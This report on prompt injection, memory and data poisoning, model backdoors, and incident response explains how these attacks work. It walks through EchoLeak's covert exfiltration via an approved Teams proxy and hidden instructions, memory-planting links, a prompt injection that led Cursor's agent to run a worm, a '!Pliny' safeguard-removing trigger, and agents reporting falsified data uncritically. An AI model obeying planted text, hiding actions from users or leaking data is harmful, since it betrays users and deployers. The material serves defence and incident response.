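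The chat window then tried to load the image automatically, which would send the details to the attacker's server. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service that was on the approved list. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the user would have seen at most a broken image.

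Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. The company had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

The attack in this case could also have continued across sessions, even though Copilot did not need to save anything. Closing the chat would have ended one leak but not contained the attack, because the email was still in the mailbox. A new conversation would have started clean, but before the fix Copilot could have retrieved the email again for the next relevant question.

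Indirect injection has since spread beyond demonstrations. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint found planted instructions on live web pages. Google drew on a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. According to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, another security company, Proofpoint, found criminals advertising tools for indirect injection in July 2026. Some services started at about $150 a month and produced malicious emails and PDF files. Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using such methods widely.

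Companies, as well as criminals, sometimes write these instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company used prompts to ask visiting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

### Memory

Ordinary businesses were also behind the largest published set of attempts to plant text in assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in from the link. The prompt contained instructions to summarise the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant saved that instruction as a preference, it could affect its answers in later, unrelated conversations.

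Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making the buttons, promoted as a way to "build presence in AI memory", helped the practice spread.

These figures count attempts. How often the assistants saved the instruction varied between products and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviours reported in Copilot. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, so the repair is simple for anyone who knows to look. Microsoft also suggests that security teams search their logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, so the team then has to check that person's saved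 memories.

The buttons share features with both kinds of injection. A stranger wrote the instruction, as in an indirect injection, but it reached the assistant as though the user had typed it, as in a direct one. A defence that treats only documents and web pages as untrusted could miss it.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how well planted memories work when the text does come from a document. They added a reusable block of text to news articles, legal filings, code and other material, then asked an assistant about each document. The block was written to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as that the user wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers then tested separately whether the assistant retrieved the false memory in a new conversation and whether it acted on it.

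When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of the memories meant to change what an agent does, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The team also tried some of its successful attacks by hand on the public websites, where Claude saved the memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in the real product, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the team chose attacks that had already worked.

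A planted memory usually had no effect until the user raised a related subject. For preferences and beliefs, a separate model selected relevant memories, and it retrieved the false one for 90% to 95% of related requests and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. When a false memory was in an agent's context during a related task, the agent acted on it 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A responder who tests a suspect assistant with a few general questions would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

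Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of defences are relevant to the NCSC argument. They used software to write a system prompt that warned the model against saving memories from outside content. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, saved 95% of false preferences without the warning and 6.2% with it. When the researchers adapted the attack to the warning, the share rose to 64.6%. With the same defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved no false memories, even from the adapted attack. A good defence can make successful attacks rare on one model, but a deployer cannot assume that it will work on another.

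Defences against ordinary prompt injection do not necessarily protect an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory attack on two agents and reports an average success rate of about 50%. It also found that existing injection defences covered these attacks incompletely, and that agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively were easier to attack. Part of the problem is that an agent retrieves saved entries without checking where they came from, so weeks later it can mistake a stranger's text for the user's own preference.

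Removing a planted memory can also take more than one deletion. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task was a separate session, and only the agent's memory carried over. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session and never intervened again. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems they used. After the researchers refined the injected text for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

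The planted text also multiplied, because an agent that retrieved it and acted on it might record what it had done in a new entry that repeated the instruction. In 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the refined text resurfaced, at least some of it came from entries the system had written or altered after the original attack. Because memory systems also summarise and reword what they store, someone who deletes the first entry and searches for the attacker's exact words could easily leave copies behind.

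A memory already full of harmless conversations offers some protection, so a new assistant with an almost empty memory may be the easiest target. When Yang and colleagues first filled the agents' memories with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the agents pursued the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With one system, Letta, they never did, but with another, Memora, they still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

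### Knowledge bases and public data

A document in a shared knowledge base can affect everyone whose questions retrieve it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 284 attacks on AI agents, summarises an experiment called AgentPoison, in which researchers inserted an attacker's content into the collection an agent searched. The agent could work normally until a matching query retrieved that content, which then drew the agent away from its task. The researchers tried filtering out improbable text and rewording the queries, but the review rates both defences as limited.

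These attacks typically take effect after a delay. In the review, 31 of the 34 attacks on memories and knowledge bases took effect only when the system later retrieved the content. Research has focused on keeping such content out. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repaired a compromised system and two supported recovery afterwards.

A research agent may also draw on data stores that its owner does not run. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested what happens when one of these stores contains a falsified dataset. They copied real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, altered the copies to support false conclusions, and uploaded them to platforms where scientists share data. The real records of traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, so they invented records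 up to 2024 that showed a trend in how often police stopped Black drivers. Each dataset came with a description that argued for its false conclusion.

The researchers then asked three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to investigate the topics. No prompt mentioned a dataset. The researchers kept the uploads private to avoid misleading anyone else, but the experiment's software made the uploads look public to the agents. The agents retrieved the falsified data in 84% of 450 runs. In just under 50%, the final report supported the false conclusion without any caveat, and the agent flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Codex was the least susceptible, fully misled in 31% of its reports, and Gemini CLI was the most susceptible, at 62%. When an agent found both versions of a dataset, it sometimes criticised the genuine one and accepted the fake.

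These datasets contained no hidden instructions, so this was not prompt injection. The agents did what their users had asked, but with false evidence. Gyevnár and colleagues call the attack "indirect data poisoning". That name could mislead a response team, because the attack does not touch the model's training data and retraining the model would achieve nothing. The team would need to block the dataset, redo the analysis and correct anything already published from it. The researchers also distinguish their attack from knowledge-base poisoning, in which the attacker knows which store the system will search. For clean-up, the main difference is that a deployer can delete a document from its own knowledge base but has to ask someone else to take down a public dataset.

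An agent can compare false evidence with other evidence, a check that doesn't work on a planted instruction. In a second set of runs, Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents audit each dataset's provenance, for example by looking for papers that cited it, checking for statistical oddities and comparing it with related data. No report then fully supported the false conclusion, although the agents still used the falsified data in 40% of runs. When the researchers told the agents only to behave like rigorous scientists, 17% of reports fully supported the false conclusion. The most useful warning signs were conflicts with other datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values, which a more careful forger might avoid.

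### How stored text reaches the weights

Data from any of these stores can end up in a training set. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that AI companies may scrape falsified datasets from public platforms. A deployer may fine-tune a model on its own knowledge base, and a provider may train on logged conversations. A log of a successful injection contains the planted text followed by the model's compliance, the kind of example that would teach another model to comply. In the closest test of this path, Boisvert and colleagues trained student models on the records of misled teacher agents, which poisoned the students.

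One logged injection would probably not be enough to change a model, since most of the fine-tuning attacks in the research needed dozens or hundreds of examples. An instruction on a popular web page could supply that many by misleading many users' assistants. Whether those examples reached the training data would depend on how the provider selected and filtered its logs. The attacker would not have to plan any of this, but the strict definition of model poisoning requires intent to change a model, so an unplanned case would not meet it.

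Deleting the web page, the memory entry and the logs will not repair a model that has already trained on them. It is still necessary, because otherwise a model may learn the same thing from them in the next training run.

### Choosing the category

Truong-Le and colleagues classify each attack by the mechanism that made it work. They count it as memory or knowledge-base poisoning only if the stored content was essential to the attack, and as prompt injection if the store merely delivered the instructions. By that rule, EchoLeak is probably an injection, even though the email was in a mailbox that Copilot searched. The distinction is hard to apply consistently. The two people who coded the attacks initially agreed on the class for 79% of the 159 they could compare.

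A response team should classify an incident by where the harmful content persists, because that determines the repair. If the content persists only in the source document, the incident is a prompt injection. If the assistant has saved it, the incident is also memory poisoning, and if it has reached the weights, the model is poisoned. The earlier category still applies, because even after someone cleans the assistant's memory, the assistant can read the same page and save the same instruction again. Microsoft labelled the "Summarize with AI" prompts this way, using one entry from MITRE's catalogue for prompt injection and another for memory poisoning. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise has separate playbooks for the two.

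Before closing a case as prompt injection, the team has to check whether the system wrote anything to memory during the session, whether the injected text is in a shared store, and whether anyone has since used the session's logs for training.

An incident can also fit both categories when the poisoning comes first. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a rare string in text that an agent read could activate a backdoor already in its weights. An investigator who found that string in a web page might reasonably suspect an injection and block the page. The agent would then behave normally, but the backdoored model would stay in service and could be triggered again if the string appeared somewhere else.

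## Has model poisoning happened outside research?

Model poisoning has probably happened outside research, but the public evidence is thin. The strongest case is the 2024 sabotage of model training at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, though the people involved still disagree about what the intern responsible did. None of the commonly cited cases is a confirmed instance of an attacker planting a backdoor in a commercial model and then using it.

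Lists of real-world poisoning tend to mix attacks on live systems with laboratory work and ordinary malware.

| Case | What happened | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot to post racist abuse | Real attack; Microsoft never disclosed the mechanism |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern interfered with colleagues' training runs | Real sabotage; poisoning only if the colleagues' account is right |
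| Pravda network | Pro-Kremlin websites published false claims that chatbots repeated | Real attempt; no good evidence that it changed a model |
| Nightshade | Artists alter their pictures to mislead models that train on them | Real attempts; effect on commercial models unproven |
| Grok 4 | One person's name seemed to switch off the model's safeguards | Possible backdoor, but an accidental one |
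| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers showed how to poison two large public datasets | Research demonstration |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers poisoned a model that predicts drug doses | Research demonstration |
| Hugging Face, May 2026 | A fake model download installed a password stealer | Ordinary malware |

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot, Tay, designed to pick up conversational patterns from users aged 18 to 24. A group of users bombarded it with racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours, and after more than 96,000 tweets, it was producing Holocaust denial and racist statements, and Microsoft shut it down. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), presents Tay as the first of four real-world cases of data poisoning.

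Tay was certainly attacked. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and apologised for having overlooked the possibility. It is less clear whether the attackers changed Tay's weights, because Microsoft never explained which vulnerability they had exploited. If Tay trained on its conversations while it was running, the attack was data poisoning, because users were writing the training data. If Tay stored and reused their phrases, the attack was closer to memory poisoning. If it just repeated what people told it to, the attack was closer to prompt injection.

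Tay is also a poor guide to attacks on current chatbots. Developers now generally train models in separate runs, so a user's messages can affect the weights only after a delay and some filtering.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after posts about the case had spread on Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) reported that the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training. According to TechNode, ByteDance added that the interference had not affected its online operations or other commercial projects. It also said the rumour that the incident had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated.

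Both sides gave fuller accounts in October 2026, after the intern had founded an AI company. He told a podcast that a newer intern had been taking other people's computing time and stopping their programs. In response, he had GPT write a program to stall or stop that intern's jobs, and he intervened about five times over ten days. He admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning", according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

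Several former colleagues then published a reply under their own names. They allege that the interference lasted from March to July 2024 and affected an image generator and a video generator. They say he altered the training code so that it adjusted the weights in the wrong direction, and disguised the changes so that the logs looked normal. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) the day after the podcast.

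The intern's account describes an attack on availability, because stopping a training job wastes time and computing power but does not teach the model anything false. His colleagues describe code that adjusts weights in the wrong direction, which changes what a model learns. That would be model poisoning by an insider, aimed at degrading the model's overall performance.

The court of first instance ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. 凤凰网 reported that ByteDance had appealed and that the second hearing was still in progress in October 2026.

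The colleagues' account of how they found the tampering is useful whichever version is right. From May to July 2024, the video team kept running into faults that affected only a few machines and did not reliably recur. They could not tell whether the cause was hardware, data, settings or code. On 30 July, someone investigating a failed job happened to notice altered code in a standard software library on one machine. The team then checked who had logged in to that machine. By their account, the intern had been attending their meetings about the faults, so he could have known what they planned to check next.

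### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The aim is for chatbots to pick up false claims, either in training data or through web searches.

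NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread and published the results in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of their responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

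Hershkovitz treats Pravda as a successful attack on training data. Part of the evidence is the more than 1,900 links to the network's sites that researchers found in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, mostly the Russian and Ukrainian ones. Developers often train on Wikipedia, so the links could help Pravda's claims get into training sets, but they don't show that any model has learned those claims. The chatbots' answers don't show it either, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article published that morning without any change to its weights. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

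*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offered a different explanation. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites (figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney, UTS 2025). The references to Pravda came almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The researchers call such a gap a data void, in which a search returns a Pravda page because there is little else to find.

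The two teams asked different questions, so the difference between 33% and 5% doesn't mean either made a mistake. NewsGuard picked claims that it knew the network had spread, which were the most likely to produce bad answers. It did not release its prompts, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. Alyukov and colleagues used very few prompts in their reply, which they describe as a preliminary audit.

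The reply is more convincing about the cause. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it by searching. If the chatbot had learned the claims in training, they would probably turn up in answers to broader questions too. A better test would be to ask the same questions with web search switched off. If a chatbot still repeated a claim that had appeared almost only on Pravda's sites, training would be the likelier source.

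The Pravda campaign may still be a deliberate attempt to corrupt chatbots, which Lawfare distinguishes from accidental exposure to false stories. Propagandists can deliberately publish on topics that few reliable sources cover. Either way, a company whose chatbot repeats Pravda's claims should start by blocking Pravda's sites from the chatbot's search results.

### Bad data for AI crawlers

Some people publish misleading data to punish or deter scraping. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to slightly alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns false associations between words and images. Hershkovitz describes this as both a protest tactic and a way to protect intellectual property.

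The use of Nightshade fits the definition of data poisoning because artists, though entitled to alter their own pictures, are not authorised to alter someone else's model. Many people would still sympathise with its use, and its legal position is unclear. The artists' intent is easier to establish than their success, because a developer may filter out the altered pictures or collect too few to affect the model. Developers who scrape pictures without asking should still expect to collect some altered ones.

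A model may also have acquired a backdoor by accident from public text. Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher, publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. Banerjee, who studies AI security at the think tank IAPS, reports that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the safeguards of xAI's model Grok 4. Banerjee attributes this to xAI training Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks are plentiful.

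If that is right, Grok 4 is the best evidence outside a laboratory that public posts can put a working trigger into a commercial model. The case would not count as model poisoning in the strict sense, because Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny meant to do it. The explanation also needs the same check as the claims about Pravda. If Grok could search X while it answered, it might have looked up the jailbreaks rather than learned them in training.

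### Research demonstrations cited as attacks

The other two cases on Hershkovitz's real-world list come from research. In the first, a 2023 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison datasets by editing Wikipedia or buying web addresses. Wikipedia releases copies of itself on a predictable schedule, and many developers train on those copies. If an attacker makes a false edit just before a copy is due, the edit stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way.

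The web addresses come from datasets such as LAION, a large list of links to captioned images. Some of the links point to expired domains, which an attacker can buy and use to host different images. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive the replacements. About $60 was enough to poison 0.01% of a dataset. These results show that the attacks were cheap and practical in 2023, but not that an attacker had carried one out.

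The second demonstration, from 2018, targeted models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that can be fatal at the wrong dose. The researchers added poisoned examples to real patient data. For 75% of patients, the predicted dose changed by 93.49% on average, and for 10% it changed by 358.89%. Hershkovitz calls this a research demonstration but lists it under a heading about real-world cases, so someone skimming the list could easily conclude that poisoned medical software had harmed patients.

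### Other incidents that get the name

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The repository was then among the site's top trending downloads. HiddenLayer's report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes how the attackers imitated the name of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and copied its description almost word for word. They added an instruction to run a script, supposedly to load the model.

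The script printed fake training output while it fetched commands from another website. On Windows, those commands installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that looked machine-generated. Six other repositories, uploaded in April under a different account, contained nearly the same script.

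This was ordinary malware presented as a model. HiddenLayer did not report any altered weights, and it advised victims to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. The theft happened when the victim ran the script, regardless of what the weights contained, so a model would have served only as bait.

Criminal cases can also be misleading, because damage to a model isn't always poisoning. In August 2026 Chinese prosecutors announced the outcome of what they called Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of an AI model. According to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), an algorithm engineer who had deleted data received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his company about 204,000 yuan. Deletion can ruin a model or the work that went into it, but unlike poisoning, it does not leave a company running a model that has learned something it shouldn't have.

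### How common is poisoning?

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them were unintentional, meaning no attacker was involved, which leaves eight or nine intentional incidents. In-Q-Tel's category for intentional incidents also includes stealing a model and working out whose data it was trained on, so between zero and nine of them could have been poisonings.

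The count also ends before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer companies relied on general models that they had not trained themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents. It sorts them by how organisations responded, not by whether anyone had attacked the system, so it does not update the 95% figure.

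In their review of earlier research, Popchanovska and colleagues write that prompt injection and data poisoning have both moved from theory to documented exploits in working systems. The public cases support this much better for prompt injection than for poisoning. All these databases also depend on press coverage, so they omit attacks that victims kept quiet or never noticed.

Attackers probably seldom bother with poisoning. Someone who wants passwords can put a malicious script on Hugging Face and have them the same day, and an attacker trying to sway an assistant's recommendations can use a link to plant an instruction in its memory. Poisoning web data takes far longer, and as Banerjee points out, attackers have little control over whether it works.

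Attackers also face a trade-off between how widely the poisoning affects a model's behavior and how easily it can be detected. Testers can fairly easily find a political bias that shows up in every answer, or a backdoor that responds to common inputs. A backdoor with an obscure trigger is easier to hide, but it only affects systems where the trigger appears, so it is useful mainly to someone with a particular victim in mind.

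There are also strong reasons to think that some poisoning goes undetected. A dormant backdoor causes no symptoms, and in laboratory tests poisoned models have done about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Developers could find crude changes to the weights by comparing saved checkpoints, but Banerjee suspects that some developers are moving too fast to look. Banerjee also argues that outsiders never hear about the most successful sabotage, because victims don't want publicity and attackers have no reason to disclose what they did.

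The ByteDance case supports both parts of that argument. According to the colleagues, a well-staffed team knew for months that something was wrong with its training runs and still found the tampering by luck. An attack that left the runs looking normal would have been much harder to find. The company confirmed the incident only after rumours had spread.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because successful concealment would also leave no confirmed cases. Amateur poisoning is probably uncommon, though. Security companies constantly look for malicious prompts and model files, and they keep finding them. If many amateurs were poisoning models, some would probably have made mistakes that gave them away, such as leaving a trigger phrase in a public dataset. The record provides very little evidence about what a patient insider or an intelligence agency may have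 done.

### What a planner can reasonably assume

Nobody has the data to estimate the yearly probability of model poisoning, so any such figure in a risk register is a guess. Planners can still rank the likely problems. An organisation that only uses other people's models is more likely to encounter prompt injection, or malware in a download, than poisoned weights. If its model starts to misbehave, a non-malicious fault is a more likely cause than any of these, at least according to In-Q-Tel's old figures.

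Organisations that train models have more to worry about. The ByteDance case suggests they should take insiders at least as seriously as strangers on the internet, and they should be able to see who changed the training code and when. If they scrape the web, they should assume that some of the content they collect was put there to mislead a model, though most of that planted content will have no effect.

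Hershkovitz goes further and advises the people responsible for government and military systems to assume that some poisoning will occur. The public cases don't prove that it will, but assuming so is a sensible precaution for organisations that foreign states have strong reason to target. It would be excessive for a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters.

The future risk is also likely to be higher than the past record suggests, because companies are now giving agents permission to run commands, read private files and make payments. A backdoor in a chatbot that could only produce text was of little use to a criminal, but one in an agent with any of these permissions is far more useful.

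## How does a poisoned model differ from compromised software?

A poisoned model and compromised software can result from the same kind of attack, such as a stolen password or a bad download. They differ mainly in what responders can do next. An analyst can read malicious code, delete it and restore an earlier version, but a model's backdoor has no lines of code to delete, and the deployer may never have had a clean version of the model. Comparing a real software incident with a hypothetical model incident makes these differences easier to test.

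### The Miasma worm

On 5 June 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories. A repository holds a project's files and a record of changes to them. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), a forensic report for the company StepSecurity, linked the shutdown to a worm called Miasma. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next.

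On 19 May an attacker used a stolen publishing token, a kind of password for uploading software, to release three malicious versions of a Microsoft Python package. Somebody reported them about an hour and a half after the first appeared, and Microsoft confirmed their removal ten minutes later. On 5 June the attacker returned, apparently through the same contributor's account, and added five files to a related repository, Azure/durabletask.

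One of the five files was a malicious program, and the other four got programming tools to run it. Three did so automatically when a developer opened the folder in the code editor VS Code or started a session in Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The fourth was a prompt injection that described running the program as a necessary part of setting up the project, so that the AI agent in Cursor, another editor, would run it. The program collected access keys for cloud services, GitHub and other tools. According to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, the worm then used the stolen keys to copy itself into any repository the victim could change.

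The attacker tried to hide the change by describing it as an ordinary code edit, dating it 9 March 2020, and including an instruction to skip the project's automatic tests. But anyone could open the files, and Kurmi could explain what each one did.

The 73 disabled repositories may not all have been compromised. Kurmi describes malicious files in only one Microsoft repository on that date. Paganini (2026), in *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories*, treats all 73 as compromised, but HaystackID's *When the worm targets the assistant* points out that the public record does not establish whether the disabled repositories contained the malicious program. GitHub may have disabled many of them as a precaution. One of the repositories held a tool that other companies' automated systems fetch from GitHub whenever they deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, so the shutdown caused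 those deployments to fail.

### A backdoored checkpoint

Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model that a stranger has fine-tuned to read claims, and uses it to decide which claims to pay immediately and which to send to an employee. Four months later, someone notices that the model nearly always approves claims that mention one repair garage. Engineers put the garage's name into test claims, get the same result, and conclude that the model probably contains a backdoor. The insurer's copy is identical to the file the stranger published, and nobody has broken into the insurer's systems.

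| Question | Miasma worm | The insurer's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone break in? | Yes, with a contributor's stolen credentials | No, the insurer downloaded the file itself |
| What can responders inspect? | Five files, the record of changes, and login and network logs | Weights, the model's outputs, and any logs the insurer kept |
| Can they reproduce the fault? | Usually, by opening the folder on an isolated machine | Only if they know the trigger, and perhaps not every time |
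| What is the fix? | Delete the files and replace every exposed credential | Replace or repair the model and review its past decisions |
| Do backups help? | Yes for the code, but not for the stolen credentials | No, because every copy has the same backdoor |
| How far does the harm spread? | To machines that opened the folder and anything their credentials could reach | To every decision the backdoor affected, and to other users of the checkpoint |
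| How do responders know it is over? | The files are gone, the old credentials no longer work, and no new malicious changes appear | The model is out of use and the review is complete; if they repaired the model, they can't be certain |

### Nobody can read the weights as code

Miasma's program was also hard to read, because the attacker had scrambled it into one line of about 4.6 million characters. But a program is a list of instructions, so an analyst can unscramble it, find the instruction that reads a password file, and work out when that instruction runs. Others can then search for the malware's files, and Kurmi advised developers to check their own repositories for them.

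A model's weights are numbers, and no single one means "approve claims from this garage". Each behaviour depends on many weights, and each of those usually contributes to other behaviours too. Microsoft's guidance on responding to AI incidents describes the root cause as a probability distribution rather than a line of code, and warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding one defect. That warning covers accidents as well as attacks. A planted backdoor does have a definite cause, because someone put it there, even if the investigators never find out how.

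There are exceptions. Researchers have planted a working backdoor by editing only seven neurons, and an investigator with a copy of the original weights could locate such an edit by comparing the two files. The insurer could likewise compare its checkpoint with the general model the stranger started from. But ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the comparison might turn up millions of differences without showing which came from the backdoor and which from legitimate training.

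The insurer has to replace the whole model or try to train the behaviour out of it, because it can't delete the backdoor as it would delete a file from compromised software.

Backups don't help the insurer either, because the checkpoint already had a backdoor when the insurer downloaded it. This has little to do with how models work, since a company that buys a program with a backdoor in its first release has no clean backup of that program either. If an insider had overwritten a good checkpoint last week, restoring the previous copy would work as well as it does for software. Restoring works only if a clean version existed and the responders can tell which one it is. Anyone who relied on Miasma's false date to choose a clean version would have gone back six years.

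### The same input can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one of the likelier tokens at random. The same claim can therefore get a different answer the second time. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte consultants for the Cloud Security Alliance, concludes that investigators have to rely mainly on replay, which means reconstructing events from logs instead of running the attack again. Those logs may not exist, because Microsoft notes that AI systems often record little and keep it only briefly to protect users' privacy.

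For the insurer, this difference is smaller than it looks, because its engineers have the weights and can switch off the random choice to get much the same output each time. A customer who reaches a model through a provider's service may not be able to do this. Some backdoors, including the seven-neuron one, also respond very reliably once an investigator knows the trigger. But investigators seldom know the trigger at the start, which is a larger obstacle than the randomness.

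Variation causes more trouble when responders test a repair. Once a developer deletes Miasma's files, the program cannot run from that folder. Suppose instead that the insurer retrains its model, which then handles 100 test claims from the garage correctly. A backdoor that still worked once in every 500 attempts would go undetected in all 100 tests about 82% of the time. The backdoor might also respond to a spelling of the garage's name that nobody tried.

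Microsoft therefore recommends testing and monitoring the model under varied conditions for a period after each stage of a repair. Meghnagi and colleagues add that changing a model can alter its behaviour in areas that seem unrelated, so the tests have to cover its ordinary tasks as well as the attack.

### The harm may lie in past decisions

Miasma was built to steal credentials, so its victims had to work out what it could have taken. They could list the credentials on each infected machine, cancel them and issue new ones. That would make the stolen copies useless, but the victims would still have to deal with anything the attacker had already done with them.

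Gold (2026), a US lawyer writing for Reuters Legal News, argues in *A new day has dawned* that poisoning changes the question from what the attacker took to what the attacker altered. Gold's example is a poisoned credit-scoring model that misjudges people from one demographic group. The model harms those people even though nobody has copied their records, so it is unclear whether breach-notification laws apply.

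If the model sorted 300 claims a day for 120 days, the insurer would have up to 36,000 old decisions to check. If the garage's name is the only trigger, staff can search for it and re-examine perhaps a few hundred claims. If the engineers suspect other triggers, that search won't be enough, and the insurer has to review every decision or settle for a sample. A new model would stop further bad approvals, but it would not recover money already paid out.

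The extent of the incident is also hard to define, because other companies may have downloaded the same checkpoint. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists among its unanswered questions when a single AI incident begins and ends, and how to count the harm one model causes across separate deployments. The insurer can finish its review and close its case while the website that hosts the checkpoint still has to deal with everyone else who downloaded it.

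Compromised software can also cause bad decisions that have to be corrected later. If somebody alters a payroll program to underpay certain staff, the employer has to recalculate old payslips after repairing it. That review is easier, though, because the employer can read the altered code to see which staff it affected and by how much. The insurer can't read a rule like that in its model, so it has to infer the affected claims from the model's behaviour.

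### Where the contrast weakens

The insurer's case involved no break-in, but many attempts to tamper with weights would. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, cites research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on models. Overwriting a stored checkpoint requires write access, and a stolen password is an easy way to get it. Investigators can then ask their usual questions about who logged in, from where, and what they changed, much as the intern's former colleagues at ByteDance say they did.

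A conventional breach can also lead to poisoning. Miasma collected keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, where many companies keep their training data and checkpoints. Kurmi does not report that the attacker used the keys to alter a model, but a company that trains models and finds Miasma on an engineer's laptop should check whether the stolen keys allowed anyone to change its weights or data. If so, the company can compare its current files with copies from before the infection.

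An attacker can poison a model through scraped web text without breaking into any system. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that none of the AI attacks they list necessarily involves malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion, so conventional alarms may never go off. The lack of an intrusion doesn't fully distinguish poisoned models from compromised software, because people also install malicious programs on their own computers, as the victims of the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face did.

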